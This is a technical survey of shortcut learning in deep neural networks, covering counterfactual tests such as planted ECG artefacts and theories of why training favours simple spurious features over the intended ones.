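# Shortcut learning in deep networks trained on raw inputs, and how counterfactual tests detect it

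## What a shortcut is and how changing an input can reveal it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model predicts the right labels from the wrong property of its input. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, so it does well on ordinary photographs but fails on a cow at the beach. Deep neural networks trained on raw data, such as pixels or sound samples, are vulnerable to this because nobody has chosen in advance which properties they may use. Researchers look for shortcuts by changing an input in a controlled way and recording what happens to the output.

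*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The researchers made 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a single star and half a single moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer below, reached 100% accuracy on these images and easily classified new ones with the same layout. When the researchers placed 2,000 shapes anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

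That figure fits a network that had learned position and almost nothing about shape. A randomly placed star lands in one of the "star" quarters half the time, so a pure position rule gets about half the images right. Position is also very easy to compute from raw pixels, because the label depends only on whether two quarters of the canvas have more total brightness than the other two. Training tends to favour rules this simple. The researchers also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image and, in this design, averages their responses over all positions. It scored 100% on both sets. Averaging discards most of the information about where a shape sits, so the architecture prevented the network from using the shortcut.

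### Rules that pass the same test

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules, which map inputs to labels, into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if any pixel is white". The next set contains the rules that fit the training images, some of which fail on new images. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses new data from the same distribution as the training data. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which in this example is to classify by shape. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but is not the intended rule.

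At least three rules pass the i.i.d. test for stars and moons: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A larger i.i.d. test does not help to distinguish them. Let *P* be the training distribution, *f* the shape rule and *g* the position rule. The rules *f* and *g* disagree only on images such as a star in the top left, which have probability zero under *P*, so they get the same score on any sample from *P*. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the work by three of the researchers, adds that position and shape are equally valid solutions given the training data, so there was never a reason to expect the network to learn shape.

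A shifted test can separate the rules by using data in which the link between shortcut and label is absent or reversed. It exposes a shortcut only if it breaks that shortcut's own link to the label. For example, randomising position exposes the position rule, but the pixel-counting rule fails only when the sizes vary too.

### A heart recording, from voltages to label

Shortcuts in real data are harder to spot than a star in the wrong corner. An electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 leads, or views of the heart from different angles, so ten seconds at 250 samples a second produces 30,000 voltages. These are the raw input, which means the data as recorded, before anyone has chosen features from it.

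*Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses several ways to diagnose the disease from an electrocardiogram. The dominant one is the end-to-end model, a single network trained to predict the label from raw input, so that training alone determines which features it uses. In 2019, for instance, Attia and colleagues trained such a network on recordings from 44,959 patients to detect hearts that pump poorly. The patterns that indicate such diseases may be too subtle for people to see, which is a good reason to try an end-to-end model but also makes it hard for a cardiologist to check what the model uses.

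The older approach uses hand-engineered features, which are quantities that a person defined in advance, such as the heart rate or the time between two waves. A newer approach reuses a learned representation, which is the set of internal numbers that a network computes from an input. The network has often been pretrained on other data. Zhou and colleagues took a network pretrained on ECGs, trained it further to output the risks of 71 conventional diagnoses, and fed those risks into a simple statistical model that adds up one curve per diagnosis.

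*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that developers who engineer features by hand have to state which aspects of the data they consider relevant. Nobody states this for an end-to-end model. The core feature is the property the model's developers intended it to use. A shortcut feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is meant to be used.

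Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted a shortcut feature in ECGs so that a recording artefact appeared in 98% of the heart-attack recordings and 2% of the others. The artefact was mains hum for one network, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording for another, and a filter setting that removes detail above about 20 Hz for a third. The rule "artefact means heart attack" uses no information about the heart, but it is right for 98% of each class. Its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes, so that chance is 0.5 with two) is therefore 0.98 on any i.i.d. test.

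In the researchers' shifted test, a random half of the recordings carried the artefact, so the same rule would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a random heart-attack recording a higher score than a random other one. The trained networks reached 0.67–0.69, so they had also learned something about the heart. Networks can rely on a shortcut to different degrees, which the all-or-nothing result with stars and moons can obscure.

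### What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither quantity causes the other and the correlation is due to chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang use the moon to illustrate a problem with this definition. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate although neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious by the statisticians' definition, but it is stable, and someone who used it to predict tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well.

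Most machine-learning researchers use the word in a non-causal sense. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common test, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation holds on new data. Other tests were whether the correlation is relevant to the task (104 papers), whether using it does harm (80), and whether a human would use it (53). Some papers were counted more than once. Each of these criteria depends on somebody's purposes. Even the first depends on which new data are used, which the papers seldom specify.

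*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines shortcuts relative to a task and the features relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is, and becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it. The survey's recurring example is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance. Water in the background is a spurious feature for that task, but if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

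The survey also separates correlations by their origin. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A correlation that comes from data collection will often disappear in data from a second source, but one that exists in the world can persist there, so a test on the second source may miss it.

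Checking which features correlate with the label does not reveal which ones are spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a toy model of restaurant reviews. Each review has a subject ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("was" or "was not") and a description ("delicious"). By construction, only the linking phrase and the description determine whether the review is positive. If half of the reviews concern pizza and half sushi, and 90% of the pizza reviews but only 10% of the sushi reviews are positive, then "pizza" predicts the label well. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment, so "pizza" is a spurious feature.

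A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose the positive reviews divide equally between "was delicious" and "was not disappointing", and the negative ones between "was disappointing" and "was not delicious". Both "not" and "delicious" appear in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so neither word alone predicts the label. Deleting "not" from any review that contains it still flips the label.

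All words are uncorrelated with the label only at this exact balance and when α = 0. Real datasets will almost never meet those conditions, so nearly every feature in them correlates with the label, whether harmful or not. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge. Partial knowledge of cause and effect may be enough, such as knowing that swapping the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment.

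An account of what a network should rely on is, if anything, needed more for voltages, because a single voltage has no meaning on its own. Varam and colleagues proposed that a network reading their ECGs should not rely on anything in the recording that does not come from the heart. This rules out mains hum, but it does not settle what to do about a patient's age, which also affects the heartbeat and is associated with disease.

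### Four ways to change an input

Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether it still could when the questioner was out of view. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not, because it was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. Machine-learning researchers now also call a model's reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans behaviour".

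In counterfactual probing, a researcher changes one aspect of an input, holds the rest fixed, and records how the model's output changes. A test on shifted data compares accuracy across two datasets, which may differ in unintended ways, whereas a probe compares two versions of the same recording. How much a probe can establish depends on how the researcher chooses the change.

An input perturbation edits the input by the same rule for every model, such as masking a region or filtering out a band of frequencies. If accuracy drops, the model probably used something the rule removed, but it may instead have failed only because the edited input looks so unlike the training data. In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) flattened the frequency spectrum of heart recordings and guarded against the second possibility with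 a sham control, which runs the whole editing procedure but puts the original spectrum back.

To find a counterfactual explanation for a model *f*, one takes a recording *x* and a different label *y*′, and searches for the recording *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′. The result should be a realistic recording that differs from the original only enough to change the model's label. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) used a generator network to make one for a detector of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The detector's probability of fibrillation rose from 0.0005 for the original to 0.7712 for the altered version, in which the P-wave, a small bump before each beat, had weakened and the intervals between beats had become irregular. Cardiologists look for both signs, which is reassuring about this detector.

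However, this example is only one recording, and Jang and Jo note that the generator may also have introduced irregularities unrelated to fibrillation. Because several things changed at once, the example cannot show which change affected the output. Jang and Jo also tried six methods for making attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its supposed contribution to the output. Four methods marked the P-wave region, and two marked other parts of the signal. Even where the maps agree, they mark a region of the recording without showing what would have to change there to alter the output.

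When researchers already suspect a particular feature, they can make a shortcut counterfactual by adding, removing or switching only that feature. When Varam and colleagues did this with their planted artefacts, the change flipped 75% of heart-attack calls for the filter setting, 81% for mains hum and 91% for the calibration pulse. The pulse and the hum are cleaner tests than the filter, which also removes fine detail from the heartbeat itself. The researchers had kept only networks that the shortcut clearly damaged, so the percentages show how strong a shortcut can become, but not how often networks learn one. The method also cannot find a shortcut based on a feature that nobody thought to switch.

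An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, often invisible change that flips the model's output. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) explains that the search for one can use the same formula as the search for a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had already called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". The two differ in their choice of distance measure. They also differ in purpose, according to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), because an explanation should make the change clear and an attack should hide it. For example, adding a few microvolts across thousands of samples in an ECG might change the output from "normal" to "fibrillation" even though a cardiologist would see no difference. This would show that the model is fragile, but it wouldn't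 identify any feature a person could name.

Still, the boundary between adversarial examples and shortcuts is blurred. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the invisible changes can alter patterns that do predict the label in the training data. When researchers probe a model of raw signals, a search for the smallest change that flips the output may return an adversarial example instead of an explanation, unless something forces the result to look like a real recording. The generator networks used to make most counterfactual images supply that constraint.

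## Theory of why training favours shortcuts

In the star-and-moon images, position predicted the training labels as well as shape did, so it is unsurprising that a network learned position. Shortcuts are harder to explain when the core feature is the better predictor. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers of hair colour. The person's hair determines the label, and their gender only correlates with it. Once a classifier uses hair colour, knowing the gender cannot improve its predictions, even on the training data, yet networks trained in the ordinary way still use gender.

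A model can learn a shortcut even when the core feature fully determines the label, as it does when the label is hair colour. In such cases, something about the training procedure itself must favour the shortcut. Many explanations of shortcut learning instead assume that the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. That may well be true of ECGs, because the voltages don't always determine the diagnosis.

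### A shortcut that predicts worse than the core feature

Puli and colleagues reproduced the problem in a very simple setting. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input *x* = [*Bz*, *y*, *δ*]. The first entry is the shortcut feature, where *z* equals *y* with probability *ρ* and −*y* otherwise. The second is the core feature, which here is the label itself. The remaining entries, *δ*, are random noise. Because *B* is greater than 1, the shortcut is larger in magnitude than the core feature. A given weight on the shortcut changes the output *B* times as much as the same weight on the core feature, and training adjusts the shortcut's weight faster.

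The researchers trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. They used 1,000 examples with 300 entries each, *B* = 10, and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the shifted test. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so a failure to fit the training data doesn't explain the low test accuracy.

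The classifier was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate on the others. Yet it correctly classified all of the hundred or so training examples whose shortcut pointed to the wrong label. It did this by memorising their noise, which does not help on new examples. A small neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples of the same kind, failed in the same way.

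### Why the largest margin can favour a shortcut

The margin *m* of an example is the classifier's output multiplied by the label. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. The usual training loss, log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right, and the loss comes to depend mostly on the examples with the smallest margins.

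Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a linear classifier can fit all its training data, its weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This favours features with a large scale, because they can produce a given margin with a small weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten of them exceptions, with *B* = 10 and 3,000 noise entries. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, which is also 1 when squared. A classifier that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. That shortcut weight gives a margin of +1 on the 990 ordinary examples and −1 on the ten exceptions.

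To fix the exceptions, the noise entries must add 2 to each exception's margin. One way is to multiply each exception's noise by its label, add up the ten results, and use the sum times a constant *γ* as the noise weights. The dot product of an exception's noise with itself is a sum of 3,000 squares, or about 3,000, so *γ* = 2/3,000 adds the required 2. The squared noise weights sum to about *γ*² · 10 · 3,000 = 4 · 10/3,000, or 0.013, which brings the total to about 0.023.

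The noise weights also shift the margins of the ordinary examples by random amounts with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so some margins would fall below the required 1. Doubling every weight raises typical margins to 2 and the standard deviation to about 0.24, so typical margins are more than four standard deviations above 1. It also quadruples the sum of squares to about 0.09, which is still far below 1.

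Instead of relying on the core feature alone, a classifier could mix it with the shortcut and some memorised noise. The argument in Puli and colleagues' proof gives a lower limit on the sum of squares for any such mixture. In this example, a classifier whose output depends at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut needs a sum of squares of at least about 0.14. The maximum-margin solution therefore depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

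The exceptions are easy to memorise because each example has many noise entries. The dot product of an exception's noise with itself grows in proportion to the number of entries *d*, while its dot product with another example's noise typically grows only as √*d*. With enough entries, the classifier can therefore correct the exceptions with little effect on its outputs for other examples.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result for *n* training examples, of which *k* are exceptions. If exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, *d* is at least *C*₁*k* log(3*n*), and *B* exceeds *C*₂√(*d*/*k*), where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants, then the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*). Its accuracy on new exceptions is no better than chance. If exceptions are rare enough, the theorem can hold even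 when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, although many researchers had blamed shortcut learning on models with too many weights.

However, the constants in the proof make *C*₁ larger than five million, so the theorem formally covers neither the worked example nor the simulation. The simulation had about 100 exceptions and only 298 noise entries. Memorising the exceptions by the recipe above would require a squared weight norm of about 4 · 100/298, or 1.3, which is more than the core feature alone requires. The classifier may have failed there partly because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution slowly, and not only because of the solution itself.

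Penalising large weights, which might be expected to discourage memorising, helped little in a version with 800 entries. A tiny penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and larger penalties made it worse. Puli and colleagues suggest that this is because the core feature needs a large weight, so a strong penalty favours the shortcut even more.

### Training for equal margins

In this setting, a classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. A classifier that uses the shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions, unless memorised noise exactly makes up the difference. Puli and colleagues prove that noise cannot do this when there are more examples than input entries, so any linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training example must put zero weight on both the shortcut and the noise.

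This suggests changing the loss so that it rises again when a margin becomes too large. The researchers tested four such losses, an approach they call margin control. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to the square of the output. Another multiplies each margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, so that the loss is lowest at one particular margin. In the linear setting, these losses raised test accuracy to 100% or close to it.

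They also tried margin control on larger networks and three standard datasets, CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds against land or water. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which it does worst. The researchers tuned the models in the first two columns of results using validation data with the shortcut labelled, and those in the last two without these labels.

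| Dataset | Ordinary, shortcut labelled | Margin control, shortcut labelled | Ordinary, unlabelled | Margin control, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, although each result is an average of only two runs. The improvement is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it. These networks have more weights than training examples, so many solutions have equal margins, and the theorem does not determine which one training will find.

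The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects shortcut learning. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and the weight penalty. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a different mechanism. In a network trained on coloured digits, individual neurons increasingly relied on colour until a single large update reset them. The likely trigger was an image whose colour pointed to the wrong label.

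### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain shortcuts by the order in which a network learns features. The gradient from each example is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*ᵐ), where *m* is again the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and about 0.007 once an easy feature has raised the margin to 5. A second feature that would have helped with the same example then gets a gradient about 75 times weaker than at the start, so the network may hardly learn it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

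Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not bring back the curved boundary.

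To prove that starvation occurs, Pezeshki and colleagues assume a network so wide that its weights barely move during training. In this setting, called the kernel regime, the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights. One can then split what the network can learn from its training data into separate directions, or features, each with a strength *s*. Let *z*₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0, which means that strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2. They prove this inequality when the two features overlap slightly in the training examples and feature 1 is stronger.

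Their remedy, spectral decoupling, is the penalty on squared outputs that Puli and colleagues later included among their margin-control losses. They tested it on Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The network must tell whether a digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

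The network with the penalty had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both this network and the ordinary one followed the colour and scored 9.4%. But the penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning the arrows does no harm as long as the reader also learns chess.

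There are two reasons for caution about this result. The researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, as is common with this benchmark. Colour is also a better predictor than shape in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which the core feature predicts perfectly.

CelebA comes closer to that case. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Part of this gain may not require the penalty, since Puli and colleagues got 72.8% accuracy on the worst group from ordinary training with well-chosen settings.

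Puli and colleagues agree that spectral decoupling works but dispute that gradient starvation explains why. The proof of gradient starvation assumes that any two training examples are nearly perpendicular. In the linear setting with *B* = 10, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut have an inner product of about *B*² + 1, or 101, so the assumption fails. Spectral decoupling still raises test accuracy to 100%, which they explain by its tendency to equalise margins. This is a good reason to doubt that the starvation theorem explains why spectral decoupling works, but it does not rule out starvation itself, because large margins weaken the gradient in the linear setting too.

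### Simple features first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions and ignore more complex features that predict the label equally well or better. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes a standard example, an experiment by Shah and colleagues. They joined pictures of cars to the handwritten digit 0 and pictures of trucks to the digit 1. Either half of the image was enough to predict the label, but the trained network used only the digit.

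Du changed the design so that the digit alone did not determine the label. In training, each digit appeared with two kinds of picture, such as cars and cats for the digit 1, and the label depended only on the picture. In the test, any digit could appear with any picture. The network predicted either "car" or "cat" for 99.7% of the images with a 1, and when the picture with the 1 was a dog, it predicted "cat" 99% of the time. It had used the digit to narrow down the options and the picture to choose between them. A simple feature can therefore override a complex one even when the network has learned both.

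Simplicity is harder to define. In the linear setting above, the shortcut and the core feature are both single numbers that differ only in scale, so a preference for simple functions does not obviously favour either. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* calls how easily a network can extract a feature its "availability", and distinguishes this from how well the feature predicts the label.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case in which the difference in complexity is clear. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Neither number correlates with the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction *λ* of the examples.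 The remaining numbers are noise.

In a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pattern both grow exponentially at first. The shortcut takes an early lead because its initial gradient is larger by a factor of about √*d*. It soon produces large margins on most examples, which suppress the gradient for XOR, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, the network reaches nearly 100% accuracy on ordinary examples and nearly 0% on exceptions, even with about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Unlike Pezeshki and colleagues, they don't assume that the network behaves linearly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early lead for shortcuts in the kernel regime.

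"Rare enough" means that *λ* is much smaller than 1/log(*d*). With more exceptions, the weight on the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut roughly matches how often it is right. The exceptions then leave enough gradient for the weight on XOR to grow. In a simplified version with one neuron, that weight grows at a rate proportional to 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), so it grows almost 30 times more slowly when 0.1% of examples are exceptions than when 10% are.

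Simulations of the full network also show that it can eventually learn XOR when exceptions to the shortcut are common enough. Some neurons then specialise in XOR and others in the shortcut, which the network never fully unlearns.

These networks train on new examples at every step, so they have no fixed set of exceptions to memorise. Puli and colleagues' classifier trains on the same 1,000 examples thousands of times, and it can keep the shortcut because it memorises the exceptions. Both results can be right, since they describe different ways of training. Large networks trained for many passes over a limited medical dataset are probably closer to the second case.

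Widening a network does not necessarily help it learn more features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that if the initial weights are very small, the neurons that come to dominate line up along a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of neurons.

The choice of optimiser can also affect how much a network relies on shortcuts. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The researchers trained a three-layer network on data with a complex core feature and a simple shortcut. The network relied heavily on the shortcut when trained with SGD, and less when trained with Adam. But switching to Adam made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues'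 crescent experiment, so this advantage is not general.

### Learning as compression

The theories so far describe what gradient descent does to the weights. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead treat learning as a problem of data compression. Imagine sending the labels of *N* examples to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a model that predicts the labels, followed by the corrections needed where its predictions are wrong or uncertain. A simple model takes few bits to send but may need many corrections. The theory proposes that a neural network behaves as if it chose the model *p* that minimises

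*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible predictor.

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples, *N*, so the best choice changes as *N* increases. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.35 extra bits per label, while the core feature takes 2,000 bits and uses 0.05 extra bits per label. The shortcut gives the shorter total description until *N* reaches 1,900/0.30, or about 6,300 examples.

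With still more data, another rule can replace the core feature. Suppose a complicated rule takes 22,000 bits to describe but wastes no bits on any example, because it uses a pattern specific to the places the data came from. At 20,000/0.05, or 400,000 examples, it becomes the rule that needs the fewest bits in total. More data would then first remove a simple shortcut and later introduce a complex one. If so, collecting more recordings from the same few hospitals could eventually make a model less robust.

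To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made their own version of Colored MNIST, in which a network again had to tell small digits from large ones. In one experiment, shape always predicted the label, and colour predicted it for 75% of the images. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when it is trained on few examples and shape when it is trained on many.

In a second experiment, they flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. Colour was useless on its own, because green meant "small" in half of the images and "large" in the other half. The rightmost column of pixels in each image contained one of 100 random patterns, or watermarks, that showed which meaning applied. A network that memorised all the watermarks could combine them with colour to predict every label. The theory predicts that a network will learn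 to do this only with a lot of data.

The researchers estimated the description length of each feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative. The more examples a network needed to predict well, the more bits they assigned to the feature. They then trained new networks on the full images, using datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell.

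In both experiments, the networks switched features at about the predicted dataset sizes. When the researchers varied how predictive or complex the features were, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to the other.

The agreement is impressive, but the predictions depend on the training process, because a feature's description length measures how quickly the same kind of network learns it. The theory therefore predicts which of several available features a network will use, given how easy each is to learn alone, but does not explain why some are easier to learn than others.

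### More data, longer training and larger networks

The maximum-margin theory also implies that more data can help, because memorising more exceptions requires a larger weight norm. In the worked example, one training example in a hundred was an exception. With 75,000 examples, memorising the 750 exceptions would require a squared weight norm of about 4 · 750/3,000 = 1, as much as using the core feature alone. The theory doesn't predict the later switch to a complex shortcut that the compression theory does, because it assumes that the core feature predicts the label perfectly. That assumption fails when labels are noisy or the input doesn't determine them, as in much of medicine, so the switch is a reason to worry in those cases.

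The theories disagree more sharply about longer training. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, longer training helps if there are enough exceptions to the shortcut, because the network learns the core feature late. Tsoy and Konstantinov find that simplicity bias grows stronger late in training on XOR-like data, and they suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new tasks. Their experiments on images that pair a digit with a photograph support this. But their data contain no shortcut with exceptions, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias explains only why the network learns the shortcut first, and that the preference for large margins explains why the network keeps using it.

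None of these theories has been proved for the large networks trained on images or recordings. The maximum-margin theorem applies to linear classifiers, in which the scale *B* of each feature is fixed, but a deep network computes its own features and can change their scale as it learns. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that maximum-margin results for deep networks usually concern margins in the hidden layers, and that a network can have a large margin there but a very small one in the input. Their own proof assumes that the weights barely change during training, which excludes most of the feature learning that distinguishes an end-to-end model. LaBonte and Muthukumar allow for feature learning, but only in a network with one hidden layer and inputs made of independent bits.

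These theories also largely leave out architecture. The convolutional network in the star-and-moon experiment avoided the position shortcut because it averaged over positions. No one could have predicted this from the margin or starvation arguments without first working out how that design changes the features. The compression theory could account for architecture, because its estimates come from training the actual network. But each estimate requires training many networks from scratch on datasets of different sizes, so Marty and colleagues used only small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

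## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training data

The theories above mostly concern simple networks and don't predict how strongly an ordinary image classifier will favour an easy feature over a better one. Researchers can measure this by planting a cue in the training data. They choose how often the cue agrees with the label, train a network, and test it on inputs where the cue is missing or points to the wrong label. Because they know what they added, they can check how much the network's answers depend on it.

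*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a simple planted shortcut to evaluate a method for detecting shortcuts. The researchers added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a new network for each proportion of marked dogs. As the proportion rose, accuracy fell both on ships with the square and on dogs without it, because the networks had learned to treat the square as evidence for "dog" and its absence as evidence against.

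### Predictivity and availability

Adding the square to more of the dog images makes it a more reliable sign of the label, but no easier to see. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied these two properties separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is the proportion of examples in which it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it. Availability has no agreed formula, so the researchers built datasets in which they could set it by hand.

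Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on *yμ*. Its sign therefore usually matches the label, and *μ* determines how often. A *μ* of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a *μ* of 1.04 gives 0.85. The two numbers also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The network sees only a list of 100 numbers,

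*x* = *α*ₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + *α*꜀*z*꜀*w*꜀,

where *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random directions of length 1. The ratio *α*ₛ/*α*꜀ is the shortcut's relative availability. Raising it makes the shortcut larger in the input without changing how well it predicts.

To find out what a trained network uses, the researchers test it on *n* = 900 inputs that cover a grid of values of *z*ₛ and *z*꜀. If *ŷ* is 1 when the network predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise, then

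reliance = (2/*n*) · ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*꜀)| ).

This is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. Even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut a little, because it carries some information of its own. The researchers therefore define

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

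For example, if the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a bias of about 0.67. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than its predictivity justifies, but the core feature may still have more influence.

The main experiments used a fully connected network with eight layers of 128 units. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, the network favoured it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias grew with network depth in a test where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as large as the core feature.

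Networks with linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, whether they were ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or tanh units, which compress large values. In another experiment, the researchers kept the two features equally large but scrambled the core feature with a random nonlinear network. Trained networks then favoured the shortcut, which was easier to recover.

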